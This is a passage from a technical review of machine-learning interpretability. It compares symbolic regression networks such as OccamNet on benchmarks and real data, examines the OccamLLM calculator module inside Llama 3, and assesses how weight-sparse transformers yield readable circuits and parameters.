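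These results apply most directly to networks that blend their options during training, such as Symbolic-KAN and MetaSymNet. OccamNet samples whole formulas, so it may have different weaknesses. For both kinds of network, the recovery rate depends on the target as well as the network, so a different set of targets could reverse a ranking. Recovery also depends on depth. In a limited test with a fourth level, the bottom-only design's rate on its best shape fell from 99.6 to 0.8 per cent.

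### Good fits and wrong formulas

Larger benchmarks reduce the dependence on a few targets. The most widely used is SRBench, which La Cava and colleagues released in 2021. According to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025), it has 130 problems with a known formula and 122 without one. The known formulas come mostly from the Feynman lectures on physics, and researchers test algorithms on them with four levels of added noise. *Call for Action* (2025) updated the benchmark and nearly doubled the number of algorithms tested.

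Papers often report two different rates on such problems. The accuracy rate is the share of runs whose predictions fit well, for example with an R² above 0.99. The recovery rate, often called the symbolic solution rate, requires the right formula. Li and colleagues measured both in testing their UniSymNet on eight older sets of short formulas with at most two variables, using 20 runs per set. The table gives the lowest and highest rate across the eight sets:

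| Method | Type | Accuracy rate (%) | Recovery rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equation Learner | Symbolic network | 0–55 | 0 |
| DySymNet | Symbolic network with a layout proposed by a recurrent network | 68–100 | 0 |
| ParFam | Symbolic network with quotients of polynomials | 98–100 | 0–38 |
| UniSymNet | Symbolic network with a layout proposed by a transformer | 92–100 | 33–75 |
| Biggio and colleagues | Transformer that writes formulas | 0–60 | 0–25 |
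| Kamienny and colleagues | Transformer that writes formulas and constants | 66–100 | 0–1 |

DySymNet usually fitted the data well but never found the formula. The Equation Learner's zeros may be partly due to the strict matching rule, which rejects a formula of the right form if one of its inner constants is slightly off. Li and colleagues were also testing their own method against others, and such comparisons tend to favour the researchers' own method. Still, the gap between how often the data were fitted well and how often the formula was found is very large, so a high R² is poor evidence that a readout gives the right law.

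Noise widens the gap between accuracy and formula recovery. On the Feynman problems in SRBench, UniSymNet recovered 66 of 116 formulas without noise and 33 at the highest noise level, while its average R² fell only from 0.979 to 0.960. *EditSR* (2026) found the same pattern for several leading methods, whose recovery rates were excellent without noise but dropped more steeply than their accuracy when noise was added. MorphingNet, a symbolic network whose units change their function continuously during training, has the best recent accuracy on SRBench. *MorphingNet* (Gao, Yi and Sun, 2026) reports an R² above 0.999 on 97 per cent of the problems without noise and on 70 per cent at the highest level. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show how often the network recovered the correct formula.

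*Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) mentions criticism that SRBench's averages hide important differences between methods, and that its evenly spread data points are unlike real physical measurements. SRBench's formulas are also public, so developers can tune their methods to them.

ERBench's 1,000 test formulas are secret. Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran five methods on them with default settings. PySR, a genetic program, did best and recovered 29 per cent, while gplearn, another genetic program, recovered 5 per cent. Operon (a third genetic program), DSR, and the transformer of Kamienny and colleagues recovered almost none. DSR had found five of OccamNet's six targets in every run, so success on a few short formulas is a poor predictor of success on ERBench. Kahlmeyer and colleagues did not test OccamNet or any other symbolic function network on ERBench, so nobody knows whether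 these networks would do better.

Formula length seems to be the main obstacle to recovery. On the Feynman formulas, PySR's recovery rate was nearly perfect for formulas with one to three operations and close to zero for those with more than 13. For transformers, the range of the data also matters. Kahlmeyer and colleagues gave three pretrained transformers points from the simple function x², and recovery collapsed when the points lay outside the range used in pretraining. This may help explain why the transformer in ERBench recovered nothing, while *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression* (2025) ranked a different one second to PySR on SRBench.

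### How long the readouts are

A recovery rate doesn't measure how long the wrong formulas are, or how much work it took to shorten the right ones. Formula lengths are hard to compare across papers because SRBench lets each method supply its own measure of complexity. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* therefore simplifies every formula with the same program before counting its parts.

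Gao and colleagues compared several methods on eight families of noise-free problems. The median formula had 31 operations and 46 constants for the Equation Learner, and 33 operations and 34 constants for a Kolmogorov–Arnold network. Operon's median formula had 13 operations and 16 constants, and Operon was about a hundred times more accurate than either. Replacing the Kolmogorov–Arnold network's learned curves with named functions roughly tripled the median error, so the published formula was not what the trained network computed.

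MorphingNet's own formulas were long too, with a median of 30 operations and 130 constants in its more accurate version. They describe the network exactly, but most people would probably find them hard to read. A separate program then tries to rewrite them by replacing a unit with a named function or merging several terms. It refits all the constants after each change and keeps the change only if the formula doesn't get longer and the error stays within a fixed limit.

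Gao and colleagues tested this program on 138 trained formulas. In 104 cases, the program's library contained the functions in the true formula, and the program recovered 96 of those formulas. One formula shrank from 92 operations and 1,478 constants to 6 operations and 9 constants. In the other 34 cases, the true formula contained functions missing from the library, and the program could only approximate it.

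Five of the eight misses kept a tanh where the true formula had an exponential. The two are easy to confuse because 1 + tanh(z) is almost exactly 2e²ᶻ when z is well below zero. At z = −6 they differ by about six parts in a million. The rewriting is also sensitive to the last digits of its inputs, so running the same steps in a different order can produce a different formula.

These results are encouraging for symbolic networks, but much of the success is due to the program that rewrites the weights. Before the rewriting, someone looking at the 1,478 constants would have had little chance of spotting the six operations.

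### What data can identify

Some failures are not the method's fault, because the data fit more than one formula. Suppose exact measurements of the line y = 2x + 3 exist at x = 0, 1 and 2. The formula

2x + 3 + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2)

passes through the same three points for every value of c. With c = 0.01, it gives 30.2 at x = 10 instead of 23. Gao and colleagues use the general form of this argument to show that no finite set of points can single out one function unless something else limits the choice.

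Restricting the allowed formulas can be enough to identify the right one. If only straight lines are allowed, two exact points determine the line. Preferring short formulas also helps, but it isn't always sufficient. For example, sin(x) and sin((1 + 2π)x) are equal at every whole-number value of x, because the extra 2πx is then a whole number of turns. Measurements taken only at whole numbers wouldn't distinguish them, but unevenly spaced measurements would.

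When the data are noisy, their range becomes important. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of distinguishing x² from x² + log(x). At x = 100, the natural logarithm adds 4.6 to 10,000, which is less than 0.05 per cent and easily lost in the noise. The logarithmic term could still be scientifically important, and measurements at small x would reveal it.

Even perfect measurements may fit more than one law of change over time. If a quantity follows u = eᵗ, its rate of change equals both u and eᵗ, so the laws u′ = u and u′ = eᵗ both fit. They make different predictions for any other starting value, but a single run can't separate them. The extra condition in *Symbolic recovery of PDEs from measurement data* has to rule out cases like this before the paper's theorem guarantees the one true law. The same paper cites a recent result that a system's equations are, in general, discoverable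 from data only if the system behaves chaotically.

Equivalent formulas, such as those for the cosine, fit any measurements equally well wherever they are defined, so data cannot determine how a function should be written. Which formula the network learns depends on the primitives, the penalties and chance during training.

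## Case reports: formulas read from real data and from a module inside a language model

Real data usually has no known formula to compare a readout with, so researchers can't calculate a recovery rate. They can still calculate prediction error, but that doesn't measure what a reader learned from the formula. What a reader learned has to be judged case by case, and it depends heavily on whether the formula's inputs have names.

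### Five formulas for American manufacturing

In 1928, the economists Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas published a formula that they had fitted to 24 years of data on American manufacturing. It relates output Y to capital K and labour L:

Y = 1.01 · K^0.25 · L^0.75

Formulas of this type became standard in economics. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Quantitative and Formal Models in Social Science* applied OccamNet to the same data, with different penalties on the number of operations and, in one run, with fewer primitives. The last column shows how much each formula's output rises if capital doubles from 100 to 200 while labour stays at 100:

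| Primitives | Penalty | Readout | Rise in output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic and constants | 0 | 26.462K/(L + 22.399) + 1.129(L − 30.227) | 21.5% |
| Arithmetic and constants | 0.1 | 0.136K + L − 11.736 | 13.4% |
| Arithmetic and constants | 0.2 | 0.0946K + L | 8.6% |
| Arithmetic and constants | 0.3 | 1.148L | 0% |
| Multiplication and powers | 0 | K^0.249 · L^0.754 | 18.8% |

All five formulas are easy to read, but they differ on how capital affects output. The formula without a penalty predicts a fifth more output from buying more machines, while 1.148L predicts no increase. The predicted effect therefore depends partly on the penalty the researchers chose. OccamNet produced a formula like Cobb and Douglas's only after the researchers removed addition, subtraction and division, so it could write little except products of powers. With a light penalty and the wider set of primitives,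 it found a formula that was more accurate than the 1928 one and simpler by the paper's count. The researchers still acknowledge strong theoretical reasons to prefer the Cobb–Douglas form.

The names K and L also help an economist find faults in a formula. With capital at 100 and labour at zero, the formula without a penalty gives an output of 84, which would mean that factories could run without workers. The Cobb–Douglas formula gives zero. No year in the data came near zero labour, so the data can't show which formula is right there. Anyone who knows that L stands for labour can still object to the 84, but would have no reason to if the inputs were called x₀ and x₁.

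### Hares, measles and economic growth

The same paper used OccamNet to find rates of change. From the Hudson's Bay Company's fur records for 1900 to 1920, it obtained these equations for the numbers of hares (H) and lynxes (L):

dH/dt = 0.130H − 0.00549HL − 0.449

dL/dt = 0.00509HL − 0.187L + 0.188

An ecologist would recognise most of these terms as the Lotka–Volterra model, a classic description of predators and prey. Hares multiply, lynxes die off without prey, and meetings between the two, which are proportional to HL, reduce the number of hares and increase the number of lynxes. The two constants at the end aren't part of the model and make little sense, because the second equation would produce lynxes even if there were no animals of either kind. The paper suggests that they may come from overfitting, and proposes ignoring them or running OccamNet again with a stronger penalty. This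 is probably the paper's best case for a usable readout, because a reader can recognise the structure, find the suspicious terms and decide what to do about them.

The measles results were less clear. For one two-year epidemic cycle in the UK, OccamNet found

di/dt = (−0.282 + 3s + 3i)/100

where i is the infected share of the population and s is the share that can still catch the disease. The standard epidemic model makes new infections proportional to si, since an infection needs someone from each group. In this formula, measles can break out when nobody has it. Of the five cycles that the researchers fitted separately, only one gave a formula with an si term. They then required a single formula for all five, with a constant c that could differ between cycles:

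di/dt = (2c·si − 2i − i² + c·si²)/100

The whole expression factors into i(2 + i)(cs − 1)/100, which is much easier to interpret, although the paper treats the terms with i² as small extras. Infections grow when s is above 1/c, shrink when it is below, and don't change if nobody has measles. Because i is small, 2 + i is nearly 2, so the formula is close to the standard model.

For economic growth, the researchers used data from 18 countries and compared OccamNet's formulas with the Solow model:

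dk/dt = sy − (n + g + δ)k

Here k and y are capital and output per worker, s is now the savings rate, n is population growth, g is technological growth and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Without a penalty, OccamNet returned c₁(k²/y + k) − c₂, which had a lower error than the Solow model but, according to the paper, no immediate economic meaning. Adding a penalty on constants gave sy − nk, and adding a further penalty on operations left only sy.

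The paper takes sy − nk as a sign that the Solow model holds widely, since OccamNet found it without strong guidance. This seems too generous. The researchers had supplied the Solow model's own variables and chosen the penalty. They had no data on g and δ, so these could enter only as a fitted constant, which the penalty discouraged. The missing terms also matter, because in the paper's simulated countries g + δ is between 0.10 and 0.20, while n starts between 0.01 and 0.05. Suppose a country saves 20 per cent of its output, its population grows by 1 per cent a year, and g + δ is 7 per cent. The full model predicts that capital will settle at 2.5 years' worth of output, but sy − nk predicts 20.

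Names don't always help a reader recognise the formula itself. In a network of citations between physics papers, OccamNet found that the number of papers y with d links follows

log y = −0.169(log d)² + 0.659 log d + 4.810

The paper reports that this formula fits better than a log-normal distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. But the logarithm of every log-normal curve is a quadratic in log d, so OccamNet had found a log-normal curve with a free overall scale. The formula is easy to mistake for something new, even though it is short and exact. Any improvement in fit must have come from the free scale or from how the researchers fitted the constants.

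### Columns without names

Dugan and colleagues tested OccamNet on 15 public datasets without using the meanings of the columns. They inferred from the datasets' names that many came from social science. For one of them, a run on a graphics processor gave this as its best fit to the training data:

cos(x₁/x₁) · cos(x₁/x₁) · (x₂ + x₃ + sin(x₀) + x₃ + x₁ − sin(x₃))

The researchers describe OccamNet's formulas for these datasets as short and easy to comprehend. This one simplifies to about 0.292 · (x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ + sin(x₀) − sin(x₃)), so anyone with a calculator could work out its predictions. But it's hard to say what they would learn, because the formula doesn't identify the outcome or what raises it, and the researchers rescaled the data, which removed the units.

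The two seemingly redundant cosines may have served to scale down the sum. Dugan and colleagues did not let OccamNet fit constants in these tests, but cos(x₁/x₁) equals about 0.54, and multiplying by it twice shrinks the sum by about 71 per cent. The genetic program Eplex, under the same restriction, produced a constant in the same way on another dataset.

On that dataset, OccamNet and Eplex found equivalent formulas, although OccamNet's search space alone contained about 2 × 10³⁰ paths. Dugan and colleagues reasonably conclude that the formula is close to the best available with those primitives. This agreement is good evidence that the search worked, but it doesn't help explain what the formula means.

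### Seven pixels and two features

Images are a harder test, because each input has a definite meaning but a trivial one. Dugan and colleagues trained OccamNet to tell handwritten 0s from 7s using the brightness of 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1. One successful run produced two formulas that use only seven of the pixels. With the letters a to g for the brightness of those pixels, the formulas are

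y₀ = tanh(10 · (max(a, b) + tanh(c) + 2d + 2e))

y₁ = tanh(10 · tanh(10 · (f + g)))

Pixel a is at (25,15), b at (26,19), c at (15,15), d at (25,10), e at (25,13), f at (18,8) and g at (20,6).

An image counts as correct only if the right output is above 0.5 and the other is not. The best of ten runs reached 92.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.8 per cent for a genetic program.

The rule is simpler than it looks because the curves are so steep. The output y₁ passes 0.5 once its two pixels add up to 0.0055, so a very faint mark at either one is enough. The output y₀ responds in much the same way to five other pixels. The classifier therefore amounts to two checks for ink. A person can predict exactly how to fool it, for example by adding a grey speck at (18,8), which will switch on y₁ in any image.

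Dugan and colleagues note that the two pixels in y₁ are typical of a 7, which leaves y₀ for the 0. But ink at pixel (15,15) counts towards y₀, and that pixel is near the middle of the image, where a 0 normally has its hole and a 7 often has its stem. The outputs may belong to the opposite digits. A reader can't settle this from the formula alone, but can see exactly which pixel to check, which wouldn't be possible from the weights of an ordinary image classifier.

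With three digits instead of two, OccamNet's accuracy fell to 59.6 per cent, while the genetic program reached 81.2 per cent. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time. Dugan and colleagues do not print the formula for this case. OccamNet could still produce a definite readout, but the rule it found was not very accurate.

They got much better accuracy on photographs by letting another network do most of the work. ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, turned each photograph into 2,048 numbers, or features, and OccamNet used these to tell minivans from porcupines. When the researchers trained OccamNet by sampling formulas, it was right 70.7 per cent of the time. Passing the training signal directly through it, with ResNet's own weights fixed, raised this to 98.1 per cent, slightly above the 97.7 of an ordinary network with as many parameters. The readout could hardly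 be shorter:

y₀ = x₁₈₃₈, y₁ = x₁₅₅₇

The system compares two outputs and picks the class with the larger one. This rule is easy to apply, but the readout would be the same whether feature 1838 responded to wheels, windows or the roads that minivans usually stand on. Someone who wanted to know how the classifier would treat a minivan in a forest would have to study ResNet. When Dugan and colleagues also let training adjust ResNet's weights, they got the same kind of rule and an accuracy of 97.3 per cent. Because that training could change what the features respond to, even a reader who already knew their meanings would have to check them again.

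### Whether labels do the work

The researcher John Wentworth argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* that this problem is general. His example is a small causal diagram in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The mathematics doesn't depend on these labels, so the same code could model how the season affects room temperature and exercise, which affect sleep, which affects the next day's productivity. If the labels are replaced with random strings, the model has the same content but no longer looks clear.

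Wentworth accepts that linking the words to the world was never the model's job, but he thinks interpretability is about making that link. When researchers find a neuron that responds reliably to trees, they have learned what it stands for. A node labelled "tree" needs the same investigation, because the label doesn't guarantee that the node tracks trees. He even suggests that unlabelled neural networks have an advantage, because people aren't tempted to think they understand them.

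The minivan classifier supports his argument well, because its formula is very simple but explains very little without labels for the two features. The argument is weaker for the manufacturing data, where K means capital because of how people collected the numbers, and a reader can look that up without examining the model. The names of the primitives are also accurate. A unit called "sine" computes a sine, which anyone can confirm by running it. So the intermediate results of a symbolic function network can have a clear meaning, provided its inputs already do.

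Readers can misinterpret even a named input, though. The measles formulas contain s, the share of people who can still catch the disease. Nobody had measured s, so the researchers generated the series with a method from an earlier study. A reader who took s for an observation would be trusting the label in the way Wentworth warns about.

A reviewer of his post agreed with the main point but found the title too strong, because size matters as well. A model that solves a problem with five unlabelled parameters is easier to understand than one that needs five thousand, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither model is easy to understand. The reviewer suggested a more modest title, that logic and probability systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

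The minivan classifier happens to come close to those smaller numbers. An ordinary output layer for two classes would have 4,096 weights on ResNet's features, while OccamNet's rule uses only two of the features. The rule doesn't show what either feature represents, but it is easier to read because a researcher has two features to study instead of 2,048.

Another commenter doubted that such small models are often available. He thought a model could be much smaller than a neural network only if people already understand the process well enough to constrain it, or if the data are too noisy to support a more complex one. Both conditions seem to apply to the manufacturing example, where 24 data points and a hand-picked list of primitives led to a formula that economists already knew.

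### An addition inside a language model

In OccamLLM, the inputs and operations are familiar, but another network sets the weights. Dugan and colleagues connected OccamNet to Llama 3, a language model from Meta, and left Llama's own weights unchanged. For every token, a small network called a decoder takes Llama's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers produce, and turns them into weights for OccamNet:

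W = MLP(a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₘhₘ) + W₀

Here h₁ to hₘ are the hidden states of Llama's m layers, and the a's are learned numbers that determine how much each layer counts. MLP is a two-layer dense network. W₀ is OccamNet's usual set of starting weights, which stays fixed. Each set of softmax weights has its own decoder.

The main version of OccamNet takes two numbers as input and has ten operations. The operations have 15 argument nodes with two candidates each, and the output has 12 candidates, the ten operations and the two inputs. With one weight per candidate, OccamNet has 42 weights. The decoders that set them have more than half a million weights of their own, even with the smaller version of Llama.

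Suppose a story has mentioned 6 apples and then 7 more, and Llama is about to write the total. The system works as follows:

1. Llama processes the text and produces its hidden states for the latest token.
2. The decoders turn these into OccamNet's 42 weights. In this case, the highest output weight belongs to addition, whose two arguments favour the two different inputs.
3. A separate program finds the last two numbers in the text, 6 and 7, and passes them to OccamNet.
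4. OccamNet adds them and returns 13.
5. Another small network, the switch, also takes Llama's hidden states and produces a number between 0 and 1. If it is above 0.5, the system writes OccamNet's answer. Otherwise, it writes Llama's next token.
6. The 13 becomes part of the text, and Llama carries on. If the story later has someone eat two apples, the same process can compute 13 − 2.

Only part of this is readable:

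| Question | Where the answer lies | Can a person read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which operation did the system use? | OccamNet's weights | Yes |
| Which numbers did it use? | A fixed rule that takes the last two | Yes |
| Why did it add? | Llama's hidden states and the decoders | No |
| Why did it write 13 instead of Llama's own next token? | Llama's hidden states and the switch | No |

The readable part could help diagnose some errors. If the system had answered "6 + 7" with 42, its weights would show that it multiplied. Llama on its own might also write a wrong total, but it has no comparable set of 42 weights to check for the mistake. However, a language model that sends "6 + 7" to a calculator shows its operation in plain text, which is easier to read than any weights. OccamLLM's advantage over that approach is mainly speed, because it needs no extra tokens to make the request.

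Many of the system's actual errors seem to have come from the switch, which nobody can read. Llama sometimes wrote phrases such as "multiplying by 3/4 gives". The last two numbers in that phrase are 3 and 4, and the calculation needs two operations, so a one-layer OccamNet can't do it. The switch should have left the answer to Llama, but it often handed over to OccamNet. Dugan and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of similar phrases in the switch's training data. They base this on the text Llama wrote, and they don't describe using OccamNet's weights to diagnose any error.

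### Arithmetic results from 2024

OccamLLM was tested when language models were poor at long calculations. Dugan and colleagues gave it 9,000 problems, including sums with seven-digit numbers, square roots and cosines, and it got every one right. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 39.5 per cent and failed every seven-digit multiplication. When GPT-4o could write and run code, it got all but 3 of 1,800 problems right, but it needed more than 54 tokens per answer on average, whereas OccamLLM used its calculator at the first step.

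The perfect score is less surprising than it sounds, because the test mostly measured whether the system could recognise which of nine operations a simple prompt asked for. Once the decoders have chosen the right operation, ordinary computer arithmetic calculates the answer.

Results were more mixed on seven further sets of problems, mostly word problems. With the larger Llama, the system averaged 94.6 per cent, against 90.0 for Llama alone and 94.2 for GPT-4o. The difference from GPT-4o is well within the margin of error. The improvement over Llama came entirely from the two sets with difficult arithmetic, one of which the researchers had made themselves. On the other five, adding OccamNet lowered the average from 96.5 to 95.0 per cent.

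### Whether readable weights are easier to control

These results show that a decoder can learn to control a small OccamNet. The hypothesis behind choosing OccamNet over a transformer or a recurrent network was that its readability would make this easier. The OccamLLM paper doesn't test that hypothesis in its main text or appendices, and Dugan and colleagues did not try either alternative in OccamNet's place.

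Dugan and colleagues had trouble with the Equation Learner, which got stuck in local minima. This doesn't fit the hypothesis well, because a person can also read that network's weights after pruning. They attribute its failure to the fact that it doesn't represent probabilities over functions. If they are right, being readable was not enough to make the network easy to control.

Much of the system's accuracy may also come from Llama. In one experiment, the researchers trained the OccamNet decoders on numerical expressions without any words and kept the usual switch. The system averaged 89.3 per cent on the seven problem sets, compared with 89.9 per cent for the version trained with text. Llama's hidden states apparently already represent the required operation in much the same way for "3 + 85" as for a story about apples. A decoder given such clear information might also have been able to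 control a less readable module.

To control a larger OccamNet, with two layers and four operations, Dugan and colleagues made the decoders' hidden layer eight times wider and drew 50,000 sample formulas per token instead of 1,000. Accuracy was 99.9 per cent on problems with one operation and 96.1 per cent on those with three. Both versions use the same rule for reading formulas from the weights, so the larger one probably needed these increases because it has more possible formulas.

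There is also reason to doubt that a decoder can produce weights more easily when a person can read them. Suppose two of OccamNet's weights are 5 and 1. One could instead store their sum and difference, 6 and 4, and have a fixed program convert them back before each use. Mixing all 42 weights this way would make them very hard for a person to read. But the decoder's last step is a weighted sum, so a decoder with different final weights could produce the mixed numbers just as well as the originals.

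If OccamNet is easy to control, the more likely reasons are that it has few weights and that each choice is independent of the others. These also make it easier to read, which may be why ease of reading and ease of control seem connected. A fair test would train the same kind of decoder, on the same examples, to control OccamNet, a scrambled OccamNet and a small recurrent network that writes formulas. It would then compare how much training each decoder needed.

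## Experiments that make transformer weights readable

Small transformers allow a fairer test than comparing OccamNet with a full-sized language model, because researchers can change the design, the training or the task while keeping the rest mostly the same. If a transformer becomes readable when only its training changes, its design can't be the only reason its weights were hard to read.

### Holding nearly all the weights at zero

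In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while keeping nearly all the weights at zero. A neuron with few connections is less able to take part in superposition.

After each training step, a program keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the others to zero. A zero weight can become nonzero again, because the next step adjusts all the weights before the program ranks them again. The program keeps every weight at first, then steadily lowers the number it keeps over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The user sets the number of nonzero weights exactly, whereas the Equation Learner's penalty does not fix it in advance.

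The models also contain one dense table, which adds a score for each possible next token based on the current one. The vocabulary has 2,048 tokens, so the table has about 4.2 million entries. Gao and colleagues allowed it because it is easy to interpret and because the sparse weights then don't need to store which tokens often follow each other.

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read all at once, so the researchers looked for circuits. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they attached a switch to every node, meaning a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They then trained only the switches to solve the task with as few nodes as possible. A switched-off node stays at its average value over the training text. The target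 loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right token.

Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. They ran the same search on a dense transformer that predicted code about as well as the sparse one. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

### A circuit with nine edges

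The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It applies to code in which a string opens with either a single or a double quotation mark and has to close with the same kind:

1. The first feed-forward layer produces two signals. One is positive at either kind of opening mark. The other is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to decide where to look. At the end of the string, most of its attention therefore goes to the opening mark.
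3. The head copies the second signal from there. A positive value favours a double closing mark, and a negative value favours a single one.

In the second step, for example, if the opening mark gets an attention score of 6 and each of 20 other tokens gets 0, the opening mark receives exp(6) / (exp(6) + 20), or 95 per cent, of the attention.

The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand it without any examples of the task. They are less optimistic about a circuit that counts nested brackets. Its six channels have 283 connections, and the parts left out of their description have another 1,217. They traced only three circuits by hand, all chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

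The bracket circuit is good evidence that a reader can use what she finds in the weights to predict a model's mistakes. The circuit measures nesting by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. If an opening bracket counts as 1 and any other token as 0, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give 0.2, and one in 10 gives 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The researchers tested this prediction on the whole, unpruned model, and it did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

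### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. One reason is that graphics processors are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. However, the researchers still find it difficult to keep the model interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

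They also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with small networks that translate between the two models' internal signals. When they changed the sparse model's signal from "double" to "single" and translated the change into the dense model's signals, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

Removing weights from an existing model would take less compute, but it may not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning a vision transformer, which classifies images, made its weights more modular but did not simplify its computation. At the same fidelity, the circuits in four pruned models used a larger share of all nodes than the original's did, by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points. The pruned models were far denser than OpenAI's, so the two results don't contradict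 each other.

### Circuits that the full model may not use

A small circuit can solve a task without being the one the full model uses, so Gao and colleagues checked that the full model does badly when they disable only the circuit. In an appendix, they acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by a stricter standard called causal scrubbing. Under that standard, any node outside the circuit should be replaceable by its value on some other text, not only by its average. Two values that supposedly mean the same thing should also be interchangeable.

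A 2026 replication gave further reason for doubt. The researcher trained sparse transformers on simple English stories and looked for circuits for three tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" after a name. The sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked interpretable. But pruning could also find a circuit for a nonsensical task, which is worrying even though it took more nodes. When the "right" answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, about 30 nodes were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

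Some parts also behaved differently after pruning. In the full model, one attention head attended to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens, which worked only because the remaining nodes were almost inactive on every token except names. One node responded negatively to female names in the circuit but positively to male names in the full model.

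The most informative test used sentences with two names, in which the final "him" or "her" had to match the first name. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model was right on 89 per cent of the mixed-gender sentences and 81 per cent of the same-gender ones, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right word almost no probability in same-gender sentences, which is what the shortcut would produce.

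One possible cause is the normalisation step before the output, which rescales the numbers in the residual stream. Pruning makes those numbers smaller, so the step magnifies the remaining nodes' contributions. Keeping the original scale made the circuits much larger but improved their behaviour on new sentences in only one of two models. Another possible cause, suggested by a commenter, is that pruning can remove nodes whose effects cancel. If one node adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, although each matters. The commenter proposed removing random or deliberately awkward subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, so that the circuit can't depend on one convenient combination of removals.

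These results count against the pruning method more than against sparse training, as the replication's author also says. They apply less directly to OpenAI's circuits, because the replication mostly set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average. Using averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, since the circuit led to a correct prediction about the unpruned model. Without a test of that kind, a low task loss and a tidy diagram don't show that a circuit is faithful to the model.

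### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did without tasks and circuits. They took single nonzero weights and asked when each one matters across the whole range of text that the model learned from. An automated procedure does the work:

1. Set the weight to zero and find the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
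2. Show these places to a language model, which writes 100 candidate conditions as short Python functions, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'".
3. Restore the weight only where the condition is true, and measure how much of the damage this repairs.
4. Restore it only where the condition is false, which should repair very little.

The measure for step 3 is

recovery = 1 − (loss with partial restoration − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

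Suppose the loss is 2.3400 originally, 2.3404 without the weight and 2.3401 with partial restoration. Recovery is then 1 − 0.0001/0.0004, or 0.75, which just meets the standard. The same calculation for step 4 must give 0.25 or less. The condition must also be false for at least half of all tokens, because a condition that is always true would give full recovery without explaining anything about the weight.

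The researchers applied this to one of OpenAI's sparse models, to a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and to Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. The table gives the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably over ten further samples of text:

| Model | Text used to write the condition | New text | Ten new samples |
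| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

An earlier workshop abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones. These figures match the middle column. The stricter check removes about half of the sparse models' successes and most of the dense models'.

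The two story models have the same architecture, so the difference between 9.6 and 1.5 per cent is good evidence that dense training makes individual weights harder to explain. The exact percentages depend on the procedure. Using a different language model to write the conditions changed them by up to 30 points, but the four models stayed in the same order.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also point out that most parameters in a sparse model count as explained, because zero weights need no explanation. In these models, 98 or 99 per cent of the parameters are zero. At least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights still have no description that passes the strict test.

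The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters. For one weight in the code model, restoring it at "import" and "from" repaired all the damage, but this doesn't show which predictions the weight raises or lowers there. The method did help distinguish between the input weights of one neuron that responds to numbers. Of its nine nonzero input weights, several mattered for numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits.

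### Transformers that convert into code

Another approach restricts what the weights can express, much as OccamNet does. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) redesigned the transformer so that a program can convert its trained weights into Python.

In this design, each part writes its result to its own named variable in the residual stream instead of adding it to a shared vector. An attention head reads three of these variables. It uses a learned table to compare two of them, attends only to the nearest matching position, and copies the third variable's value from there. As in Symbolic-KAN, each choice starts as a blend of options and narrows to a single option during training. A program then converts the trained model into code.

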